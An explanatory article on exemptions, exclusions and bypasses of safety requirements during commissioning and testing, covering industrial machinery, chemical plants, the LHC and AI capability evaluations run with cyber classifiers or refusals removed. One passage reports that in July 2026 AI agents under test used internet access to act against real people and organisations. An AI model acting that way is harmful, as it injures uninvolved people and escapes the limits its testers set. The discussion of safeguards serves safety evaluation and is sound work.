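# Exemptions from safety requirements during commissioning and pre-deployment testing

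## Why new systems are tested before their safeguards are complete

Commissioning is the stage in which people first run, adjust and check a newly built or altered system, from a single machine to a whole chemical plant, before normal operation begins. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do something similar, called pre-deployment testing, when they test a new model before releasing it or putting it to use. In both cases the system being tested can hurt someone, so safety rules may require safeguards. A safeguard is anything that prevents or limits harm, such as a fence around a robot, an automatic shutdown or a filter on an AI model.

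Many safety requirements suit a finished system better than an unfinished one. During commissioning, some safeguards may not exist yet, and others may interfere with the test. Someone then has to decide whether the test can go ahead, and on what terms. An exemption is permission, for a stated purpose and period, not to meet a stated safety requirement.

### From assembly to normal use

A production line that stamps and packs metal parts might have a press, two robots and a conveyor, each from a different supplier. One company acts as main contractor and so counts as the manufacturer of the whole line. Its fitters install the machines in the customer's factory and run each one separately. If the machines meet their specifications, the fitters run the whole line, compare its behaviour with the design, and correct any faults they find. DGUV's *Trial operation of machines and assemblies of machinery*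 (2019), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls this stage trial operation. The manufacturer is still responsible for the line during this stage, even though it is already in the customer's factory.

Trial operation ends with handover, an agreed date on which responsibility passes from the manufacturer to the customer. Putting into service is the customer's first use of the line for its intended purpose, and in the European Economic Area the line must by then meet all applicable product law. Normal operation follows. If the customer rebuilds the line five years later and test-runs it again, that is also commissioning, but it is not trial operation in this sense, because the manufacturer's responsibility ended at handover.

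Chemical plants and refineries go through similar stages, but the names differ slightly and can be confusing. In the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI Process safety management framework element 13* (2016), written for companies whose plants could cause a major accident, "handover" can mean when the construction crew passes equipment to the commissioning team. This handover comes before commissioning, whereas the production line's comes after it. Start-up, which brings the plant into operation, is a further step with its own approval. The Energy Institute classes commissioning and start-up as a high-risk operation.

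### Safeguards that nobody has built or specified yet

A safeguard may be missing from a test because nobody has built it yet, because nobody can specify it yet, or because it would hide what the testers want to measure. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so anyone judging a test needs to know which one applies.

The simplest case is a safeguard that has not been built yet. On the stamping line, some fitters may be testing the press while others are still mounting the conveyor, and the fence that will enclose both has gaps in it. DGUV illustrates its guidance with a line in about this state, with part of a fence standing and the emergency switch-off circuits already working. Everyone knows what the finished fence should look like, and finishing it only takes time. The argument for testing anyway is mostly about the schedule, because a fault in the press costs less to fix before the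 fitters have attached everything else to it. That reason is real but fairly weak, since the fitters could wait.

Process plants manage the same problem with a "punch list" of unfinished work. Under the Energy Institute's scheme, workers must finish category A items before the commissioning team accepts the equipment, and category B items before start-up. Category C items can wait until the plant is running, and each is typically assigned to a named person with a completion date. The category therefore determines whether a missing safeguard delays the test, so putting a pressure-relief valve in category C would be worrying.

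Waiting does not help when the engineers lack the information to design the safeguard. The press needs a light curtain, a device that projects a plane of light in front of the tool and stops the press when a hand breaks it. The curtain has to stand far enough back that the press has stopped before the hand arrives. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, from the United States workplace-safety regulator, gives the basic rule for the minimum distance:

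*D* = 63 × *T*

Here *D* is the distance in inches, 63 is an assumed hand speed in inches per second, and *T* is the time in seconds that the press takes to stop. A press that stops in 0.20 seconds needs at least 12.6 inches, and one that stops in 0.30 seconds needs 18.9. If a fitter guessed 0.20 for a press that takes 0.30, a hand moving at the assumed speed would reach the tool a tenth of a second before the press stopped. A fuller formula from the American National Standards Institute adds the reaction times of the controls and the curtain, an allowance for variation in the brake, and the distance a hand can pass through the light before the curtain detects it.

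OSHA requires a measured stopping time for the press, and the position of the light curtain depends on that measurement. Companies therefore have to run the press with a timing device attached before they install the curtain.

### Safeguards that would hide the result

AI testing provides the clearest example of testers removing a safeguard even though it works.

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or code, and most current models learned to do this from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. Some safeguards are in those other components, so testers can remove them without changing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann,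 Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean an AI that can plan and act towards a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites or delegate work to other agents.

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do on its own. For cyberattacks, evaluators often build a simulated computer network and give an agent a task, such as finding protected data on the network. They run the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. In ordinary use, a developer may also add a cyber classifier, a filter that detects and blocks attempts to use the model for cyberattacks.

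If an agent attempts twenty cyber tasks with the classifier switched on and completes none, the score does not show whether the model lacks the skill or the classifier stopped it. In the second case, public safety depends entirely on the filter, and filters fail. Casper and colleagues cite a competition that found more than 60,000 ways around the safety guardrails of 19 AI products. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, therefore runs its cyber evaluations with the developers' classifiers off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that the purpose is to measure the models' maximum capability, and describes the practice as common in the field.

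Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers cannot simply switch this behaviour off, so some researchers test "helpful-only" versions without the refusals. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as Casper and colleagues point out, so evaluations tend to underestimate risk. Removing the refusals corrects some of that bias, but no established method can give a confident estimate of the worst case.

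The score of a model tested without its filters overstates what an ordinary user could do with the released product, because the public will get the model with filters. Somebody must therefore also test the filters, switched on and under attack, to measure how well they prevent misuse.

The measurement argument also supports leaving out only the safeguards that distort the measurement. A classifier that blocks attacks clearly distorts a test of attacking skill, but preventing the agent from reaching other people's computers mostly does not. The distinction can be hard to draw, though. AISI, for example, gave its agents open internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it.

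### The circle between testing and specification

Engineers need test results to specify safeguards such as the light curtain, but they need safeguards to run those tests safely. AI developers face a similar problem, because they must test what a model can do before they can decide how strong its filters and containment need to be.

Engineers usually break the circle with a provisional safeguard, which they set from rough knowledge with a wide margin and adjust once they have measurements. For the press, it can be as crude as a barrier well out of reach of the tool, with nobody inside it while the timing device takes measurements. The final curtain can then be placed much closer to the tool.

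The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Mechanical Vibration* (2024), whose text is identical to the international standard ISO 20816-3, describes two vibration limits for machines such as turbines and large fans. An alarm warns that vibration has reached a set level or changed markedly, and the machine can keep running for a while as someone investigates. A trip marks the level beyond which further running can damage the machine, so operators must reduce the vibration at once or shut down. The alarm should be set a little above the machine's own normal vibration, or baseline. A new machine has no baseline, so engineers base the first alarm on similar machines, or on the values that buyer and seller agreed for acceptance, and adjust it after the machine has run for a time.

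Under the standard, vibration of up to 4.5 millimetres per second is acceptable for unrestricted long-term running of a large machine on rigid supports. The standard recommends setting the alarm above the baseline by a quarter of that figure, or about 1.1. If the buyer agreed to accept the machine at 2.8, the first alarm would be set at 3.9. If the machine then settled at 1.5, the alarm would be lowered to 2.6. A developing fault that raised the vibration to 3.0 would trigger the alarm at the second setting but not at the first.

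The loose first alarm is tolerable because the trip still protects the machine. Trip levels depend on how much force the design can withstand, so they are generally the same for all machines of a similar design. For this class of machine, the recommended ceiling is about 8.9 millimetres per second. Engineers can set the trip before the first start, but they need baseline data to set the finer warning.

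The beams of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, can carry enough energy to damage the accelerator itself. Interlocks guard against this by blocking dangerous actions until set conditions are met. But operators can often find the right settings for the equipment only with a beam running, as *Beam Transfer and Machine Protection* (2016) explains. For example, they have to align the collimators around the beam's path. The designers therefore let operators "mask", or disable, certain interlocks while the beam is weak. Above a set intensity, the control system automatically ignores the masks and the interlocks take effect again.

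The designers could have loosened the interlocks' thresholds for the early runs instead, but *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) explains that somebody would have had to restore them all afterwards and might have made mistakes. The intensity limit was provisional. In the early design years, around 2000 to 2004, little was known about what such beams would do to equipment. Early operation showed that the limit was too strict, because quirks in the instruments that track beam position meant that operators needed fuller bunches than expected, with about 100 billion protons in each. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) stresses that a beam below the limit has a low potential for damage under stated assumptions, and is not harmless.

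Provisional safeguards require either a gentle way to run the system or figures from similar systems. AI evaluators have weaker forms of both. They can restrict an agent's tools and network access, but this may lower the score they are trying to measure. They can also reuse settings from earlier models, but this works only while the new model resembles the old ones. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models, but in July 2026 agents under test used that access to act against real people and organisations.

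### Exemption, exclusion and bypass

It is easy to confuse an exemption with two other things that leave a safeguard out of action.

An exemption is granted by someone with the authority to do so. *How we use our exemption powers* (2023), a policy of New Zealand's workplace regulator, WorkSafe, defines an exemption as legal permission not to comply with a particular requirement for a specified period. All other duties still apply, including the general duty to eliminate or minimise risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

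Nobody has to grant an exclusion, because the rule does not apply to the activity. Under DGUV's reading of European machinery law, for example, a line in trial operation does not have to comply if its manufacturer has not yet placed it on the market. German worker-protection law still binds the manufacturer throughout the trial.

A bypass is a physical or software action that stops a safeguard from working, such as taping down the switch on a guard door or changing a setting. It removes the protection whether or not it is legal.

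Unfinished safeguards, bypasses and exemptions can each occur without the others. Fitters who run a production line before its fence is finished have not bypassed the fence, though they may still need an exemption. A worker who tapes down a door switch to meet a deadline has bypassed a safeguard without permission. The LHC's masks are a bypass that the designers planned, with an automatic cut-off. When AISI switches off a cyber classifier, the bypass is authorised because AISI is the developers' trusted testing partner. It also needs an exemption only if a law required the classifier to be on during the test.

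## Checking which safety duties still apply during an industrial test

An engineer who wants to run an unfinished machine should first check whether each safety law applies to the test, because an exclusion from one law has no effect on the others. Some laws contain an exclusion that covers the test. Where a law does apply, a regulator may have the power to grant an exemption. In the United States, aviation and medicine have separate rules that replace the ordinary ones during tests.

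### Trial operation under European machinery law

European machinery law sets requirements for how machines are designed and built, including their guards and emergency stops. These requirements take effect when a machine is placed on the market or put into service. Placing a machine on the market means supplying it for the first time, as part of a business, for distribution or use in the European Union (EU). *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines putting into service as the first use "for its intended purpose".

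The stamping line is meant to make parts, and fitters who run it to find faults are not yet using it for that. The main contractor also has not supplied it to the customer. DGUV therefore considers that machinery law does not yet apply. For the same reasons, the German Product Safety Act does not apply either.

DGUV was writing in 2019 about the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the new Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission. DGUV's reading probably still holds under the Regulation, which keeps the same two events and does not mention trial operation in its articles on scope and definitions. But there is no official guidance on the point yet. As of November 2026, the Commission had released only four chapters of its guide to the new law, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that the machine-safety software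 company IBF Solutions keeps up to date. Those chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

The exclusion is narrower than it first appears. If the main contractor bought the press as a complete machine, the press builder placed it on the market, as the Regulation defines that term, by selling it to the contractor. The press therefore has to comply even though the line around it does not yet. A factory that builds a line for its own use never places it on the market, but the Regulation still counts the factory as a manufacturer, and the line must comply from its first use for its intended purpose. A customer who rebuilds a five-year-old line will also struggle to rely on the exclusion, because the line went into service years ago.

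The European Union also excludes machines specially designed and built for research for temporary use in laboratories. A prototype of an ordinary production press would probably not qualify. Exhibitors can show a non-compliant machine at trade fairs if a visible sign states that it does not comply and that they will not put it on the market until it does. If they demonstrate it, they must take adequate measures to protect people. The Regulation sets no such conditions for trial operation.

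The conditions for trial operation come from worker-protection law instead. The Regulation lets each member state make rules to protect people while they install or use machinery. German law requires the main contractor to assess the hazards, take measures against them and instruct the fitters. The fitters must use their safeguards and stay out of areas that they have no permission to enter. These duties are general, and DGUV wrote its guidance because existing rules gave no details on trial operation. The contractor may run the press before the fence is complete, but has to protect the fitters from it by some other means. (The EU's AI Act contains a comparable exclusion for testing, with limits of its own.)

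### Machines under construction in British law

An exclusion can also come from a court. In *Parvin v Morton Machine Company*, a fitter told an apprentice, Parvin, to clean the grease off a machine that their employer was building. The fitter started the machine while Parvin was cleaning it, seriously injuring him. Parvin's union took the case to court under the Factories Act 1937, which required employers to securely fence every dangerous part of any machinery. In March 1952 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him, holding that the fencing rules did not apply to machines that a factory was making as its products, according to Hansard (1953), the record of parliamentary debates. Under this ruling, a factory using one lathe to make another had to fence only the first. A junior minister, Harold Watkinson, admitted that the result might seem astonishing.

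The judges reasoned that people may have to work on a moving machine while they build, adjust or test it, and that a guard could make the work impossible. That is true of many tests, but it applies less well to Parvin's accident, because cleaning off grease did not obviously require the machine to be moving. A rule against starting a machine during cleaning would have protected him without hindering any test. The Act's restrictions on cleaning by young workers did not apply either, because the exclusion that removed the fencing rules depended on what the machine was, not on what the work required.

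In December 1952 an MP, Barnett Janner, asked the Minister of Labour, Sir Walter Monckton, to introduce legislation to reverse the decision. Monckton replied, according to Hansard, that applying those sections to machines under construction or repair "would involve serious practical difficulties". He added that he still had the power to make special regulations for such work under another section of the Act, though he doubted that it was possible. His answer did not satisfy the Amalgamated Engineering Union, which had nearly 900,000 members.

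The union did not want fences on half-built machines either. C. R. Hobson, an MP and union member who had spent his working life in engineering, told the House of Commons that fencing a machine during construction or testing was "utterly impracticable". He wanted special regulations to give injured workers some redress. The ministry agreed to investigate, although it believed such accidents were few and its inspectors were already warning factory managers about dangerous practices. In November 1953 Monckton reported, again in Hansard, that it would be "quite impracticable" to frame regulations on fencing these machines. Hobson had already conceded that point, and Monckton did not address whether other rules, such as one on who may start a machine and when, could have worked.

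Workers whom the Act did not cover could still sue for negligence and claim state benefits for industrial injuries. MPs disagreed about how much the right to sue was worth. Charles Doughty said a successful negligence claim brought the same damages "to a penny" as a claim under the Act but might be harder to prove. Hobson said it brought considerably less. Whoever was right about damages, a worker suing for negligence had to show that the employer had been careless, while a worker suing under the Act had to show that the employer had left a dangerous part unfenced.

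Britain has since replaced these fencing rules. Under the UK Government's *Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, "use" of work equipment means any activity involving it, including starting, programming, setting, repairing and cleaning. For a few years, the courts still kept something like the *Parvin* distinction. In 2004, a case about a mechanic repairing a police van reached the Court of Appeal, which held that the regulations covered the equipment a worker uses but not the thing the worker is working on. The House of Lords overruled that decision in 2008, as Clarke explains in *Work equipment is under control*.

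The 2008 case concerned a technician injured while repairing the closer on a control-room door on a North Sea oil platform. According to New Law Journal's *Spencer-Franks v Kellogg Brown & Root Ltd and others* (2008), the judges considered what the closer was for. People used it whenever they entered or left the control room to do their jobs, so it was work equipment, even while someone was repairing it.

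This may leave part of the *Parvin* gap open. One of the judges, Lord Rodger, reasoned that a business does not keep machinery merely to program, repair or clean it, so equipment counts only if it serves some practical purpose in the business. A lathe that a company is building for sale serves no such purpose in that company's workshop. A press being commissioned in the customer's factory is harder to classify, because the customer bought it for work but has not started using it. The ruling did not concern commissioning, so a site manager would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

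Whatever the answer, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 still requires British employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. Since the law changed in 2013, though, injured workers have generally had to prove negligence to win damages, even when their employer has broken the 1998 regulations. Their position on compensation is therefore close to Parvin's after he lost.

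### Exemptions that a regulator grants

In Western Australia, nobody may use certain equipment, such as a tower crane, until the state's workplace regulator has registered it. The rule is meant to ensure that a competent person inspects the equipment after installation and commissioning, and to inform the regulator that it exists. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Exemption 23 of 2023* (2023) relaxed the rule by allowing companies to use the equipment for 30 days after they applied for registration. (This regulator is separate from New Zealand's WorkSafe.)

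The exemption had four conditions. Before anyone used the equipment, the company had to commission it and have a competent person assess it as safe. The company had to keep the records ready for an inspector. It had to submit its application before use began. The permission lapsed after 30 days, so a company that applied on 1 March 2024 and was still unregistered on 31 March had to stop using its crane. The exemption itself expired on 30 March 2025.

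This was a class exemption, which covers everyone in a described group. The acting commissioner granted it on her own initiative, so no crane company had to apply. WorkSafe Western Australia advises companies that cannot meet the conditions of a class exemption to apply for a specific one. Under its *Exemption request* procedure, the applicant must name the regulation they want to be exempt from and the period the exemption would cover.

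The commissioner found that the exemption did not increase risk, because the company had already put the relevant safety controls in place by that stage. This is plausible, and it also shows how narrow the exemption was. Companies no longer had to wait for the regulator to process an application, but they still had to meet every requirement for brakes, guards and inspections. The exemption would not have allowed an engineer to run a crane before its brakes were ready.

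A parallel exemption for mines had the same four conditions and reasoning. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Granting of extended exemption from requirement(s) of the Work Health and Safety* extended it in November 2025 until 31 January 2026. Four days before that date, WorkSafe extended it again, to 31 March. The ordinary rule therefore may not return on an exemption's stated expiry date.

US workplace law allows an experimental variance when an employer needs one to take part in an experiment "designed to demonstrate or validate new and improved techniques" for protecting workers (quoted in OSHA, 2025). The experiment therefore has to be about safety itself. A company testing a new kind of light curtain might qualify, but the variance would not cover testing a new press before its light curtain arrives.

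OSHA also requires the employer to prove that workers will be at least as safe during the experiment as they would be under the standard. Each participant must sign a statement that they are taking part knowingly, willingly and voluntarily. The employer must certify that it has told them about the plan, the risk and their right to withdraw. In OSHA's *Experimental Variance Application* (2011), the employer describes the hazards and explains how it will provide equivalent protection. OSHA says the employer must have the variance before it begins any testing.

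OSHA's other variances are no better suited to commissioning. A permanent variance is for an alternative method that is at least as safe as the standard. A temporary variance is for an employer who cannot meet a new standard by the date it takes effect, and the U.S. Code lists the acceptable reasons, such as building work that will not finish in time. A factory that installs a press years after the standard took effect cannot use a temporary variance. OSHA does not accept inability to afford compliance as a reason for either type.

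A US employer may do better to look for a testing allowance in the standard itself. OSHA's lockout rule, for example, normally requires workers to lock off a machine's power before servicing it. They can restore the power for a test after clearing away their tools and moving everyone to safety, but they must lock it off again before they resume servicing.

### Separate rulebooks for test aircraft and medical devices

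A manufacturer has to fly a new aircraft to show that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, should approve its design. The FAA issues an experimental airworthiness certificate for those flights rather than waiving the ordinary rules one at a time. Each certificate is issued for a stated purpose, such as research or showing that the design complies. For a research aircraft, the applicant describes the experiment, estimates the number of flights or the time needed, and names the areas where the flights will take place.

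Federal aviation regulations then set special rules for the flights. Pilots must test the aircraft over open water or sparsely populated areas, where air traffic is light. They must stay inside an assigned test area until they have shown that the aircraft is controllable throughout its normal range of speeds and manoeuvres and has no hazardous characteristics. They must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental, and they generally cannot carry passengers or goods for payment. On flights to show that a new design meets requirements, the manufacturer must also provide for emergency escape and parachutes. Most of these rules limit how many people would be on board or below if the aircraft crashed.

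Medical devices have a similar arrangement. An investigational device exemption lets a company test an unapproved device, such as a new heart valve, on patients. The name is confusing because the exemption frees the device from premarket approval and a list of other requirements but imposes a full set of rules for the study. If the device poses a significant risk, the sponsor of the study needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people. For most other devices, the sponsor needs only the board's approval and follows a shorter list of rules.

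Patients must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions. The sponsor must monitor the study, label the device as investigational and avoid promoting it as safe or effective. It cannot charge more than it needs to recover its costs. If the sponsor decides that an unexpected harmful effect presents an unreasonable risk to patients, it must stop every study, or part of a study, that presents the risk. It must do so within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first hearing of the effect.

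### Who decides, and what remains owed

| Arrangement | Who decides | What no longer applies | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial operation under EU machinery law | The manufacturer, by reading the law | Design and construction requirements for the line, until supply or first intended use | National worker-protection law |
| *Parvin* and the Factories Act 1937 | The courts | Rules on fencing, and on cleaning by young workers | Liability for negligence |
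| Western Australia's class exemption | The regulator, for a whole group | The wait for registration, for up to 30 days | A competent person's assessment and all other duties |
| US experimental variance | OSHA, for each application | One way of meeting a standard | Equal protection, with consent and a right to withdraw |
| US experimental airworthiness certificate | The FAA | The need for a standard airworthiness certificate | Limits on purpose, place and passengers |
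| US investigational device exemption | The review board, and the FDA if the risk is significant | Premarket approval and several other requirements | Consent, monitoring and duties to stop |

An exclusion is the easiest of these to misuse, even in good faith, because the manufacturer alone decides that the law does not apply, and nobody checks until an inspector visits or somebody gets hurt. An exemption at least produces a document with conditions that an inspector can compare with what is happening on site. A manufacturer that relies on an exclusion would be wise to write down which law the exclusion applies to, why the test falls outside that law and which other laws still apply.

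The arrangements also protect different people. Machinery law mainly protects those who will use the finished line, so it makes some sense for its requirements to wait until the line is finished. The fitters face the danger before then and depend on worker-protection law. The aviation rules do a good deal to protect people on the ground. These people have no say in the test and may not know it is happening, so the FAA restricts where the aircraft may fly.

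### When maker and user share a site

The customer's staff often have reasons to be near a production line during its trial. Suppose some load metal into the press because the main contractor is short of people. The contractor is responsible for the line until handover, but the customer has duties to the loaders as their employer. If the press crushes a loader's hand, the contractor can argue that the customer sent the loader in, and the customer can argue that it had not yet taken over the line.

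The oil-platform case shows how long such an argument can last. Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR) employed the technician, and Talisman Energy operated the platform. The court that first heard the case held that KBR was not responsible because it had no control over the door closer, whereas Talisman did. The technician and Talisman both appealed. The Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, dismissed the technician's claim because it held that the closer was not work equipment. When the case reached the House of Lords, the companies' lawyers agreed that if Talisman was liable, KBR would be too. The technician won nearly five years after the accident. A platform with a known operator is also a much simpler setting than a half-built production line with several contractors.

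*Safe use of work equipment*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, places duties on those who own, operate or control equipment, and also on businesses whose employees use it, whoever owns it. These overlapping duties make it harder for everyone to escape liability, but they don't establish whose permission a fitter needs before stepping past a barrier.

DGUV advises the companies to define their responsibilities in writing and to appoint a trial leader who understands how the parts of the line interact, has authority to give instructions and is always reachable. The leader has to coordinate closely with the site supervisors, because several companies may be working on the line at once.

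The companies can agree on who gives instructions and who pays for faults, but they cannot delay when machinery law applies by writing a later handover date into the contract. If the customer starts filling orders with the line two weeks before that date, the contractor may still be responsible under the contract, but the customer is arguably already using the line for its intended purpose. That would count as putting it into service, and the line would have to comply with machinery law from that day.

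## Deciding whether an exemption is justified

Once an engineer knows that a safety requirement applies, someone has to decide whether the test justifies setting it aside. A manufacturer that relies on an exclusion should consider the same question.

### What the applicant should show

An applicant should be able to show five things:

- Nobody can meet the requirement yet, or meeting it would defeat the test.
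- No safer test would give the same knowledge.
- The risk has a limit.
- The people exposed are few, informed and protected.
- The exemption has an end.

The fitters on the stamping line have a good reason to run the press briefly without its light curtain, because they need to measure its stopping time. That need does not justify running it this way for another week just because nobody has had time to mount the curtain.

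The applicant should state what the test is meant to establish and check whether a safer test could establish it. Operators of a chemical plant can check the pipes for leaks with nitrogen before letting in flammable gas, and can test many of the pumps with water. Some facts cannot be established with safer substitutes, such as how quickly a full-scale reaction heats up with the real ingredients.

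A risk has a limit if the applicant can describe the worst likely outcome and what would stop it from getting worse. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published as a consultation draft by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2026, says inspectors should consider whether a company could reverse a risky situation, or otherwise recover control, if events departed significantly from the plan.

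The number of people exposed is often the easiest thing to change. In May 2018, a crew at Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, was pressure-testing a chemical reactor before start-up. The pressure rose abnormally, and more than 2,000 pounds of ethylene escaped through a relief valve and caught fire. According to *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, 21 injured workers needed treatment off site. There were 266 people at the plant at the time, more than a pressure test needs, and most of them were presumably there for other work.

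The exemption can end on a set date or at an event, such as when the fitters have the stopping time. ONR advises inspectors to be cautious when a company keeps extending a period of higher risk because it has not finished the work that would end that period.

### How two regulators decide

New Zealand's WorkSafe and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) both publish criteria for exemptions. HSE's criteria, set out in *Consideration of a request for Exemption to relevant offshore statutory provision* (2023), apply to offshore installations such as oil platforms.

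| What the applicant should show | WorkSafe | HSE, offshore |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is unworkable | Needs a good reason, unless the alternative is safer than complying | Needs reasons, and grants exemptions only in "exceptional circumstances" |
| No safer test would do | Not listed | Not listed |
| The risk has a limit | Protection must be similar or greater | The alternative must be at least equivalent to the intent of the law |
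| Few people are exposed, and they are informed and protected | Considers the effect on workers and others, and may consult them | Needs details of consultation with the workforce and its outcome |
| The exemption has an end | Sets an end date, after which the holder must comply or apply again | Needs start and end dates |

Neither regulator asks whether a safer test would be enough, probably because both wrote their criteria to cover every kind of exemption. The general duty to reduce risk partly fills this gap, but an applicant should still answer the question.

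WorkSafe says it may grant an exemption for reasons that include an out-of-date requirement, circumstances the company could not foresee or control, and a cost grossly disproportionate to the risk. A company might qualify if a supplier delivered a guard late, but it should not if its schedule never allowed time to fit the guard.

HSE wants applications at least four weeks before the work begins, or six if the case is complex. Under its own timetable, it decides 38 to 42 days after submission, so a company that applies only four weeks ahead could still be waiting on the day it planned to start. If HSE refuses, the company can appeal.

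Both regulators expect an exemption to change how a company protects people without making them less safe. Read strictly, this expectation rules out any test that leaves workers in more danger for three days, however useful its results.

ONR takes a different view. Under its draft, periods of heightened risk are sometimes "unavoidable or even necessary", and a company may accept one that it has assessed and justified. The company must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and consider how large it is, how long it lasts and who bears it. ONR had non-routine work in mind, not everyday start-ups, and the first run of a new plant is arguably closer to non-routine work.

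ONR's approach seems more realistic for commissioning, because some tests cannot be as safe as normal operation. However, it is harder to enforce, since people can disagree about what counts as justified. A rule requiring equal protection is clearer, but it gives applicants an incentive to claim that a weak substitute is as good as the safeguard it replaces.

### Why plants suspend shutdown functions at start-up

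A chemical plant's shutdown system has many separate functions, each of which stops part of the process when a sensor reading crosses a limit. Engineers usually choose these limits for steady running, so even a fault-free start-up can cross them. For example, a furnace's flame sensors shut off the gas when they detect no flame, but the burner can't light until gas is flowing, so someone has to override the sensors to light it.

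Some overrides are therefore unavoidable. Many plants go further and suspend whole functions during start-up, relying on operators to watch the process. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?* lists five assumptions behind this practice and disputes all of them. Its author, Luis Garcia, worked for Siemens, which sells software for the alternative he recommends.

Garcia argues that relying on operators as the last layer of protection during start-up, in place of the suspended functions, adds to the risk. The process is least stable then, and operators are already changing flows, watching alarms and deciding whether to abort. The most common assumption is that operators with a written procedure can fill this role, because start-ups are too rare and short to matter much.

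Plants also differ, which makes it hard to write a common standard for starting them. Garcia accepts this, but doubts that making the right decisions during a complicated start-up is easier for an operator than automating them was for engineers. Published standards already prescribe how to start burner systems, which gives his view some support.

Engineers also tune a plant's ordinary controls for steady running, so those controls may cope badly with a start-up. This is a reason to keep the shutdown functions available, even on the related assumption that start-up differs so much from steady running that designers would have to create a second shutdown system that conflicted with the first.

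The remaining assumptions are about knowledge. Starting a plant depends heavily on operators' judgement, such as how long an override should last. The timing of each step is also hard to check without good simulations. Garcia points out that a written procedure requires just as much knowledge from the operators. Companies often ask for that knowledge only after the software is finished. He adds that a manual procedure is very difficult to simulate, so its timing is even harder to check.

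Garcia's argument is strong for a plant that restarts every few years, because its staff know what a normal start looks like, but weaker for a plant's first start. He concludes that anything in the operating manual can go into the software, but a new plant's manual is partly guesswork. A wrong limit in the software could repeatedly shut down a healthy plant until somebody bypassed the software too.

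### Why start-up may need the most protection

*Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several reasons why start-ups are dangerous. Instructions may be inexact, valves may be in the wrong position, and operators may have worked long hours during the shutdown. Some plants start up so rarely that their staff have little practice.

In February 2019, during a start-up after maintenance at the Phillips 66 refinery in Wood River, operators opened the wrong valve and sent hydrocarbons into a heat exchanger that they should have bypassed. About 50,000 pounds escaped in eight minutes and caught fire, injuring a contractor, according to EPA. Nothing in EPA's account suggests that anyone had suspended a shutdown function. The accident is evidence that plants need their safeguards more often during start-ups, but not that bypassing those safeguards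 causes accidents.

The statistics on start-up risk are weaker than they first appear. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reports that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, but that figure comes from a 1992 collection of large property losses. The CSB also cites a 2010 study of refineries, in which half of incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. But AIChE found that only three of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of a continuous process, though those three killed 22 people.

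None of these sources gives a reliable hourly incident rate, which is the figure an applicant needs, but the refinery study allows a rough guess. If start-ups and other infrequent events took up 5% of the time and produced half of the incidents, they would have about 19 times as many incidents per hour as normal running. The 5% is an assumption, and the bypasses themselves may cause some of the extra incidents.

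The CSB advises against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting during a start-up. This would still allow a planned override to light a burner, but would not allow a shift crew to override a high-pressure shutdown because it keeps stopping the plant. The engineers who plan the burner override know why the sensor will give a misleading signal, whereas the shift crew is only guessing that the signal is misleading.

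*General platform operations*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), allows offshore operators to take safety devices out of service for start-up if they keep the number to a minimum, mark each device and monitor what it would have monitored. But they need the regulator's approval to bypass the emergency shutdown, fire detection or gas detection systems for start-up. A low-pressure sensor may have to be out of service for a pump to start, but a gas detector rarely interferes with start-up and may be the only warning of an unexpected leak.

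### Changing the limits instead of removing them

Engineers can also write shutdown logic for start-up. When a furnace starts, the logic can first require a high flow of air to clear out any leftover gas, then accept a lower flow for lighting the burner. It can override the main flame sensors for a short, fixed time, but only while another sensor detects the pilot flame. The limits change, but the furnace has some protection at every step.

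Garcia's main example is a drier, a vessel of absorbent granules that removes moisture from a hydrocarbon gas. Drying gives off heat, so a low temperature means that the granules can't absorb any more moisture. The shutdown function stops the gas from flowing onwards when four of the six temperature sensors read below 110°F, so a cold drier would trigger it at every start.

In the manual procedure, operators bypass all six sensors, open the valves and gradually raise the flow. They restore each sensor once it has stayed above 110°F for at least 20 seconds. If they have not restored all six within 10 minutes, they should shut the drier down. In the automated version, an operator presses a start button and raises the flow. The logic handles the override and stops the process if the drier has not stabilised within 10 minutes, so the procedure does not rely on operators remembering to restore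 each sensor or being willing to abort.

The example also shows why start-up logic needs testing. The flow rises by 5 gallons a minute every two minutes, so it takes at least 10 minutes to reach its target of 30. If the drier warms up only when the flow is near the target, the logic will abort a healthy start. The designers cannot be sure that 10 minutes is the right limit until they run the drier.

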